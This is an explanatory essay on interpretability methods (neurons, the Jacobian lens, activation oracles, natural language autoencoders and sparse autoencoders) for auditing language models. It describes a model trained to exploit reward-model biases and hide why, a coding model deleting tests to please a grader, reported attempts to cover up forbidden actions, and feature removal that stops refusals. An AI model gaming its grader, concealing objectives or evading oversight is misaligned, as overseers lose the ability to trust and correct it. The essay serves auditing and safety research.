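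Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, thinks the field drew the wrong lesson. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in most current models have both because they multiply two numbers:

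$$a_n = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_n \cdot h)\,(u_n \cdot h),$$

where $h$ is the vector that enters the MLP, and $g_n$ and $u_n$ are weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns very negative ones into almost zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign. The neuron then adds $a_n w_n$ to the residual stream, where $w_n$ is a fixed vector. If the gate is at 2, a second factor of 3 adds $6w_n$ and a second factor of −3 adds $-6w_n$. These can have quite different effects, so it makes sense to describe each pole separately.

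The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits of the contexts in which poles are active, and Cammarata calls it a broad pointer, not a precise score. It depends on whether weak activations count. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. It also depends on what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages belong together. The audit tool also sometimes mistook one job for several. It looked only at the preceding text, so it listed unrelated jobs for a Titanic neuron that was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Cammarata would have left the figure out, but early readers felt lost without one.

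Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things started with one job and expanded from it. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This shows that a poor design can make neurons hard to interpret, but not that it explains every such neuron in a language model.

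Some of the older evidence for superposition in language models is mixed, and it comes from small models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used probes to look for more than 100 features in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, but middle layers had neurons that each seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature.

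In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the selected experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, the model would typically assign about 6% less probability to the correct next token.

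They then traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. A mode that appears once in a million tokens hardly affects these statistics, so rare modes deserve attention from anyone investigating misbehavior.

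Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in three ways. First, a judge model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Second, the researchers switched a neuron off and put back activations that a model had predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Third, they used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The 95% accuracy is the least impressive of these results, because random text is easier to rule out than near misses would be.

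### How many neurons, and on what text?

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, to find how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

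That's a lot of neurons to read, even if each one is clean, but most of them may have nothing to do with the behavior in question. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful to what the model does. So a person might be able to trace one wrong answer with far fewer neurons, but could not account for everything the model does on a token that way.

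Goodfire's experiment also did not prune or count the model's "shared expert", which processes every token. Once inneratom-ai included it, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router, the component that assigns tokens to experts, had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not checked whether this happens in Goodfire's model and has not yet tested the 90% estimate.

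Another objection concerns the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what documents Goodfire used and wants to see the same tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. This matters for safety because people often investigate models for what they do on strange inputs, where a description that works on web pages might fail.

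### The Jacobian lens

Understanding a neuron requires knowing both what activates it and what it adds to the residual stream. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) shows which words the model becomes more likely to produce because of an activation or any vector a neuron adds.

An older tool, the logit lens, takes an activation from the middle of the model and passes it straight to the last step, which turns the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. This skips all the layers in between, so it goes wrong when those layers would have changed the activation a good deal. The J-lens replaces the skipped layers with their average effect. If $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$ and $h_L$ is the final one, that effect is the matrix

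$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives how much number $i$ of the final activation changes, on average over many texts, when number $j$ at layer $\ell$ rises slightly. Leaving out rescaling, the token scores are

$$W_U J_\ell h_\ell,$$

where $W_U$ has one row for each token.

Suppose activations had two numbers, "Paris" had the row $(1, 0)$ and "blue" had the row $(0, 1)$. For the activation $(1, 2)$, the logit lens would give "Paris" a score of 1 and "blue" a score of 2. Now suppose the later layers have the average effect

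$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $J_\ell h_\ell = (5, 1)$, so "Paris" scores much higher than "blue". The later layers mostly use the second number in $h_\ell$ to produce "Paris", even though it looked like "blue".

To compute the matrix, a program runs the model on a text and then works backward from one number of the final activation. Each backward pass yields one row of the matrix for every earlier layer at once. An eight-billion-parameter model with activations of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 backward passes per text. If 1,000 passages of 100 tokens were enough for a good average, this would take about

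$$4{,}096 \times 2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^5 \approx 6.6 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations,}$$

or roughly five hours on one H200 at 40% of its peak speed. That is less than half the computation for running a billion tokens through the same model to train an SAE, and it covers every layer. The finished matrix for one layer takes up 34 MB.

The J-lens needs no labels and can't make up an explanation, because it only multiplies matrices. But it can miss things. If an activation promotes "yes" in half of all contexts and suppresses it just as strongly in the other half, the average effect is zero and the J-lens shows nothing. It also lists only single tokens, so a reader has to guess at any idea that takes a phrase to express. Tom McGrath of Goodfire has cautioned that something the J-lens doesn't show may still be present, and that an audit needs a stronger guarantee, according to ZURB's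 *you can see inside the model now you still cant trust it*.

### What neurons write, and what they are good for

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the J-lens on neurons in open models. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the token "John". An existing automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John.

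A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. This is good evidence against the idea that models pack unrelated concepts into neurons at random. A neuron can only add multiples of one fixed vector, so if that vector combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both every time. However, the J-lens could have missed concepts that don't correspond to particular words.

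Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

Superposition still exists in the residual stream. Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons all write into activations of 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors have to overlap even if every neuron stands for exactly one thing. The dispute is about whether neurons are a good unit for interpreting the model, and the evidence now suggests that they often are for strong activations in recent models.

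In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and steer models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and their J-lens readouts. Without labeled examples, the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods.

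Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the base version also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Outsiders can do this only if the developer has published the base version.

Anyone can see what single neurons do to Qwen3-8B in the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website whose makers pushed every neuron up and down in turn and asked the model who it was. They changed the residual stream by

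$$h \leftarrow h \pm \alpha\, r\, \frac{w_n}{\lVert w_n \rVert},$$

where $r$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and $\alpha$ is at most 1.25. The push could therefore be longer than the activation itself. In about 4% of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when the only difference was which prompts the computer processed together. It's an entertaining catalog, but a single reply to a single question says little about what a neuron does in normal use.

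### Activation oracles

With neurons and the J-lens, a researcher has to interpret lists of words or passages. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as what language a text is in or whether the model has detected that it is being tested. The researcher inserts an activation into the oracle's prompt in place of a token, then types the question.

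Researchers have to train the oracle on activations whose content they already know. They can create these by putting an instruction early in a conversation, for example to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, and recording activations later in the conversation. They then train the oracle on questions whose answers are in the instruction. This requires no hand labeling, but the training covers only things that researchers can put into a prompt. The oracle may or may not work on anything else.

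Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles for Claude Opus 4.6. The oracles' scores rose or fell by about 10% when the researchers reworded a question. One oracle, asked why the model had handled a request about bypassing electronic locks as it did, gave a made-up, unrelated reason about memorable brand names. The training data was narrow, so better oracles are surely possible. But oracles have a built-in weakness, because the question can suggest the answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can give a plausible reply without using any information from the activation.

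It helps to train the oracle on a simpler task first. The PastLens method trains it to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text that came before an activation. This takes little compute and worked about as well as starting from the more elaborate models described next. After too much of this training, though, some oracles tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question.

### Natural language autoencoders

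A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation without receiving a question. It works like an SAE in which a paragraph of English replaces the list of active features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, build it from two copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The activation reconstructor (AR), which keeps only the layers up to the one where $h$ came from, reads the description and tries to rebuild $h$. The training loss is the average squared error,

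$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right].$$

To report how well this works, they compare the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than the average.

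Plain copies of the model produce nonsense at first, because the verbalizer has never been given a mid-layer activation in place of a token. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut passages off at random points, record the last activation, and have Claude briefly summarize what a model would need to consider to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The warm start brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

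The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes a group of descriptions for each activation, and each description gets a higher reward the lower its reconstruction error. Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The average is 0.4, so training makes the description with an error of 0.3 more likely and the one with 0.5 less likely. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. Nothing in the loss requires readable English, so the researchers add a penalty for drifting from the style of the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

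The verbalizer and the reconstructor could in principle develop a private code inside normal-looking sentences. To check for one, the group paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and reordered their points. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on two servers with eight H100 GPUs each, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,700 at $3 per GPU-hour, not counting the warm start or failed attempts. For R1, the verbalizer would be a second model with 671 billion parameters, and training it would take much more memory than running it.

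Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it must write five million tokens to describe every token of a 10,000-token transcript, and the researchers consider longer transcripts impractical. Others may be able to skip the training, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published their code and trained NLAs for several open models. These NLAs also seemed to work on fine-tuned versions of the same model, though the researchers did not study this carefully.

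### Can a reader believe the descriptions?

NLA descriptions contain many false statements, and the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it was repeated at neighboring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for repeated themes.

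A reader can catch these mistakes by looking at the text, but statements such as "the model suspects a test" are much harder to check, and the researchers' error rates don't cover them. One way to check them is to edit the description and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the NLA produced a description suggesting that the model was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

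Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but the description may still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a nickname can pick out a person without being true of them. They accept that editing experiments like the one with the rhyme show a causal connection, but not that the state is a plan or a belief.

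Evaluation awareness is a good test of this objection. NLA descriptions mentioned evaluation in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 benchmarks, and on seven of those the model never mentioned it in its own text. Mentions rose when the researchers steered the model toward evaluation awareness, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. They have a point, since the section sign that Donnelly and colleagues trained into Qwen also tracked exam-like formatting. The NLA evidently detects a real difference between tests and ordinary use, but the evidence doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested.

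Another worry is that an NLA might restate the input, which would allow good reconstructions but teach the reader nothing new. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do see some verbatim quotation, but the description is too short to hold the whole context. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) measures the copying in NLAs for Qwen3-8B. On average, descriptions from a standard NLA shared a run of 2.8 tokens with the source text, compared with 11.2 tokens for a version that received 12 neighboring activations.

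They also trained a reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-activation NLA. Recent text alone therefore accounts for much of what makes an activation recognizable, so a high FVE is weak evidence that a description reveals anything about how the model is thinking.

The NLA's descriptions do more than copy the text, however. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B predict traits of a writer, such as age group or native language. Its predictions were nearly always better from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself, so the activations held information that the model could not output when prompted. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. An outsider studying a small model should therefore try giving the text to a stronger one before paying for an NLA.

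### Longer training can make an NLA less useful

Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores on a range of tests over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, scores on secret-word tests and on detecting artificially inserted concepts mostly kept improving, but two others fell even though the reconstructions were still getting better. One measured whether the descriptions named a plausible method for a math problem that Qwen had answered without writing out its reasoning. The other measured whether the descriptions revealed when a book was written.

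A likely reason is that the description has limited space and training rewards whatever helps rebuild the activation. A phrase from the text may help rebuild it more than a remark about how the model solved the problem. An outsider who trains an NLA should save copies during training and compare them on tasks like the intended one, instead of keeping the copy with the best FVE.

Results on one test barely changed after the first 100 rounds. In that test, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question in which a mark pointed to a wrong option, and a judge read the NLA's description to decide whether the mark had caused the mistake. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. That would be a serious limit, because an explanation should answer questions such as whether the model would have chosen the same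 option without the mark.

They had more success reducing false claims. In a final 50 rounds of training, they gave the verbalizer extra reward for claims that a judge model could confirm and a penalty for ones it could refute, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, an announcement about a Korean language program became an "academic event or presentation announcement". To cover long transcripts with less compute, they also averaged the activations of neighboring tokens before describing them. This helped with fabricated facts that spanned several tokens, but it diluted information at a single token.

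### Choosing between them

| Tool | Preparation | Cost of each reading | Labels needed | Risk of invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Run the model on a large body of text and describe what activates each neuron | Almost nothing | None | None in the activations, some in the descriptions |
| J-lens | Backward passes, perhaps hours on one GPU for a small model | One matrix multiplication | None | Very low, but it can miss a lot |
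| Activation oracle | Fine-tune a language model | One short answer | Questions with known answers | High, and the question can suggest the answer |
| NLA | Warm start, then 576 GPU-hours for a 27-billion-parameter model | About 500 tokens | None, but another model writes the first summaries | High for details, lower for repeated themes |

Neurons and the J-lens take little enough compute to use on a whole transcript. An NLA makes more sense for the few tokens where something odd happens, and mainly as a source of ideas. If its output suggests that a coding model deleted tests to please a grader, the outsider can look for neurons related to grading, weaken them and see whether the model stops deleting tests. An NLA used for ideas in this way has helped AI agents find the cause of planted misbehavior.

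Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into understandable parts toward tools that help with present problems. Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now prioritizes work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned behavior that models don't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted actions.

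Part of the reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. The company also has incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could make measurable progress.

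Cammarata draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the work on neurons, and thinks understanding whole networks may be far more feasible than the field believed. Both views could be right, because full understanding may have become more realistic but still be too slow for people who have to explain a model's recent behavior.

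## What is lost when the original training data is missing?

A model's developer can train an SAE or an NLA on the text the model learned from. An outsider has to choose substitute text, and the choice matters because an SAE mostly learns features for concepts that come up often in its training text.

| Text | What it tends to reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, books and code | A wide range of topics | Habits of a chat assistant, such as refusing |
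| Chat logs | Responses to requests, style, refusals | Subjects that users rarely raise |
| Reasoning traces | Typical steps in a long chain of thought | Most other things |
| Text the model writes itself | The model's own patterns | Anything it seldom writes unprompted |

### Web text and chat logs

The usual substitute is a large public collection of general text. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the Pile, a mix of academic papers, books, code, web pages and subtitles, the standard dataset for training SAEs. Another option is to borrow a different model's training text. The SAEs in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) read activations from two Qwen3 models running on text from the published training data of SmolLM2, a much smaller model. This text probably covers a good part of what Qwen3 learned from the web, but it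 is less likely to cover what Qwen3 learned when Alibaba turned it into an assistant.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* shows that an SAE trained on web text can capture a chat model's refusal direction less well than one trained on chat logs. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations at the end of harmful and harmless requests. The paper compares two SAEs trained on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model, with identical settings and 400 million tokens each. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the chat logs that Goodfire used for Llama. A single feature from the chat SAE matched the refusal direction more closely than 32 features from the web SAE combined.

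The chat feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. Its nearest equivalent in the web SAE responded to words like "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared. On 100 harmful requests, removing the chat feature's direction from the activations stopped refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction. The researchers think the web SAE lacks a matching feature because the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so using one of about 32,000 features for such instructions would improve the SAE little.

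By the standard measure, the web SAE explained 75% of the variance on chat text and the chat SAE explained 81%. This small gap is little indication that the web SAE lacks a clean refusal feature. *Llama Scope* relied on averages of this kind to test base-model SAEs on chat text.

The text even mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat logs reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's own activations on the Pile. But these results come from one tiny model, with one SAE per combination. A larger dictionary might also have found the refusal feature in the Pile.

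Goodfire came to a similar view with Llama-3-8B. In *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, McGrath (2024) reports that SAEs trained on web text had interesting features, but that these transferred less well to chat. McGrath suspects that many important features are active on the special tokens that mark conversation turns, which ordinary web pages don't contain. The missing tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen researchers wrapped their web text in chat formatting and the web SAE still did worse.

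Combining many kinds of text is one possible solution, but when Goodfire tried it, more features were dead or very rarely active, and many of the readable ones seemed less suitable for steering. McGrath guesses that, with a fixed amount of text, more variety means fewer examples of each concept. If so, mixtures should do better with longer training.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) recommends the opposite, training SAEs on text about one subject. It cites an SAE with 34 million features that had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs. SAEs trained on medical text had more specific and more interpretable medical features than the general-purpose *Gemma Scope* SAEs. An outsider who suspects a coding model of deleting tests could train an SAE on transcripts of programming tasks with failing tests. This only works for someone who already has a suspicion, and very narrow text might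 lead the SAE to split one concept into many minor variants.

### Reasoning traces and text the model writes

Goodfire trained its R1 SAEs on reasoning text. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) also trained its SAEs on reasoning traces alone, using 430,122 sentences that models such as QwQ-32B wrote in answer to 12,102 exam questions. It averaged the activations over each sentence before training. Averaging suits a search for kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an answer, but it dilutes anything the model represents at only one or two tokens.

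Reasoning traces also contain many stock words, which can mislead a researcher. Researchers often find "reasoning features" by picking those that are more active on reasoning than on other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) concludes that many features chosen this way respond to cue words instead. A feature that only detects the word "wait" will separate reasoning from other text, and strengthening it will make the model write "wait" more often, so it passes two common tests without representing anything about the reasoning. The evidence that Goodfire's R1 feature represents backtracking would be more convincing if the feature were also active when R1 backtracks without a stock phrase.

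An outsider can also train SAEs on text the model generates, which might stand in for the missing data because it reflects what the model learned. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FaithfulSAE* by giving each model only the marker that begins a text and letting it continue. They collected roughly 100 million tokens per model and compared the resulting SAEs with ones trained on web text.

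The results were mixed. For five of seven models, the SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer "fake features", which Cho and colleagues define as features that are active on more than 10% of random, meaningless input. These SAEs also did better in 12 of 18 comparisons on classification tasks. But for most models, fewer of their features reappeared when the researchers trained a second SAE from different starting weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, 9.1% of features reappeared, compared with 10.7% when the SAEs were trained on the Pile, so neither set of features was close to stable.

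A lack of variety in the generated text may explain this. The first tokens of Llama's passages covered only about 10% of its vocabulary, and those of Gemma 2B's passages covered 0.4%. Which model generated the text did seem to matter. Two runs of an SAE for Pythia 2.8B shared 29% of their features when both used that model's own text, and 23% when both used text from Pythia 1.4B, even though the two models had learned from the same data.

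Cho and colleagues did not test chat or reasoning models. For those, sending the model real user requests and saving its replies would probably make more sense. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains replies from many chatbots, so it may not include behaviors specific to the model under study. Even the model's own replies won't include behaviors that the requests don't trigger.

### A model trained to exploit its grader

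A model may have learned something that no outsider would think to include in a substitute dataset. Anthropic created such a case for an auditing game, in which investigators try to find a behavior that experimenters have hidden in a model.

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores replies roughly as people would. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these biases as real and included references to a fictitious University of Oxford paper. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and never to admit why.

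The model also exploited the other five biases, though it hadn't been trained to. It had apparently learned to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly. Adding chocolate to an omelette recipe is one symptom of this. To win the game, an investigator has to find the root cause that connects this symptom with dozens of other odd habits.

Three of four human teams succeeded. The one that failed had no access to the training data, although Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. One researcher on the fastest team needed only 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active SAE features until one led to the documents about reward models. Searching the training data for text similar to that sentence worked just as well, so the SAE may have been little more than a complicated way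 to search the data.

The SAE was more useful for explaining why the model put chocolate in the omelette. Searching the training data for the recipe returned other recipes, but some of the features active during the recipe were about reward model biases. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

However, Anthropic had trained this SAE on text that included the invented documents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025), Bricken and colleagues had AI agents play the same game. Single agents won 13% of the time, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were important. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own data but failed with one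 trained on text without the invented documents. An outsider can build only the second kind.

### What a public SAE picked up

The failure may have been only partial. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated the flawed model using Llama 3.3 70B. They examined it with Goodfire's public SAE, which was not trained on the invented documents. They summed each feature's activity over many prompts at the token that introduces the assistant's reply, then looked at the 20 features with the highest totals.

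One feature was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending a movie or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. In ordinary Llama, the same feature was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry and some machine learning text.

Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for. They ran no auditing game and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know. An outsider who saw the feature labeled something like "technical content" might well have skipped it. A more careful outsider could have noticed that decimals, movies and voting all activate it and guessed that the habits have a common cause, but could not have identified that cause from the feature alone.

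*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* identifies features in the recreated model whose activity differs between replies that hide the objective and replies that admit it. Some of the difference comes from ordinary patterns of wording that the training strengthened, so the features respond to more than secrecy.

### Why the NLA found the root cause

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the original Haiku model again, under conditions closer to an outsider's. They trained an SAE and an NLA on the same layer, using only generic text. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the model and use different combinations of tools. Without access to training data, agents with the NLA found the root cause in 12% to 15% of attempts, and agents without it in less than 3%, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The SAE had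 features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but the agents reported no feature for reward model bias in general.

In a typical successful attempt, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the reply, and found one that called the behavior an example of known reward model biases. Some descriptions named the Oxford study.

The text used to train the NLA never mentioned that study, but the NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contain what the model learned from the invented documents. Training only has to teach it to put activations into words, and this skill can carry over to subjects outside the training text. An SAE, by contrast, starts with random numbers and learns only from the activations it receives. If generic text almost never activates the concept of reward model bias,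 nothing in training pushes the SAE to form a feature for it.

The verbalizer might find only "chocolate in a recipe" in the activation and add the part about reward models from its own knowledge of the documents. The agent would still identify the right root cause, but the description wouldn't show that the model had represented reward models while it wrote the recipe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer can in principle infer things the activation doesn't contain.

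Their results with other layers are some evidence against this. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. If the verbalizer were adding the connection from its own knowledge, it would probably do so there too. A cleaner test would be to start an NLA from the ordinary Haiku model and see whether it still mentions reward models when it reads the flawed one.

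The dependence on layers is a problem for outsiders. The researchers chose the successful layer because earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward model bias there, and an outsider would have no such hint. The same group's NLAs for three ordinary Claude models all read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and an outsider who copied that choice would probably have missed the root cause. Training NLAs for several layers would reduce the risk but multiply the compute required.

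### How the graders defined success

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports. A report won if it showed that the model had learned about its reward model biases as a documented phenomenon. The agent could show this by naming the Oxford study, finding the training documents, or finding internal evidence that the model classed its own behavior as reward model bias. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted Claude's instructions until its grades matched theirs, then used those instructions unchanged for all the attempts.

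The option of winning with internal evidence was new. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added it because the 2025 instructions gave such reports too little credit. The change is reasonable, since an agent without training data can hardly produce a training document, but it also favors a tool that outputs sentences an agent can quote. Human teams in 2025 had to meet a broader standard that included listing the biases. The NLA mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

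The 12% to 15% can't be compared directly with the 13% from 2025, because the auditing agent and its software had changed as well. It is still a low rate. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 13% of the time, ten of them would include at least one correct report with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{10} \approx 75\%.$$

An outsider would then have to pick out the correct report without an answer key.

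Access to the right data remained more useful than the NLA. Agents that could search the text from the first stage of training often found the invented documents there almost immediately, and the NLA gave these agents no further advantage. The NLA did help agents that had all of the training data. They did worse than agents with only the first-stage text because they expected the problem to come from later training and searched mostly there.

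### Choosing text for an NLA

An outsider's NLA should start from the exact model under investigation. NLAs seem to work on other fine-tuned versions, but a verbalizer copied from ordinary Llama would lack whatever a fine-tuned version has learned since. Reading the output is also a practical problem. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* ran the published NLA code on fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Giving an auditing agent the description of every token was not feasible, so it selected tokens by how well or badly the NLA had rebuilt their activations.

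The summaries used to warm-start the NLA also matter. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced them with entirely implausible ones for Qwen2.5-7B. After the full training, the NLA rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible. NLAs were more robust to irrelevant statements in the summaries. So an outsider can do the warm start without the original training data, but can't tell from a good reconstruction score whether the substitute data was good.

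### When Claude answered in Russian

Anthropic's investigation of a flaw that nobody planted shows what access to the data adds. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on one such prompt, which mentioned vodka. The descriptions suggested that the model was already treating the user as a native Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

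They then counted the languages named in the NLA's descriptions of five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the language it switched to appeared in the descriptions well before the model began to use it, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared. This made it unlikely that the NLA was naming languages at random.

The model seemed to infer a hidden native language from very little evidence. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply mistakenly left in the original language. Training on such examples would reward the model for guessing the original language. The researchers later found data that matched this description, which is strong circumstantial evidence that the faulty examples caused the language switching. Retraining the model without them would be a firmer test.

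An outsider with the weights of a model that had this flaw could repeat most of the investigation. They could collect replies in the wrong language, train an NLA or use a published one, replace suspicious words in the prompt, and count the languages in the descriptions. They could also form the same theory about untranslated replies. But Anthropic saw the problem in early versions of the model, and outsiders usually receive only the finished version, in which the developer may already have fixed it.

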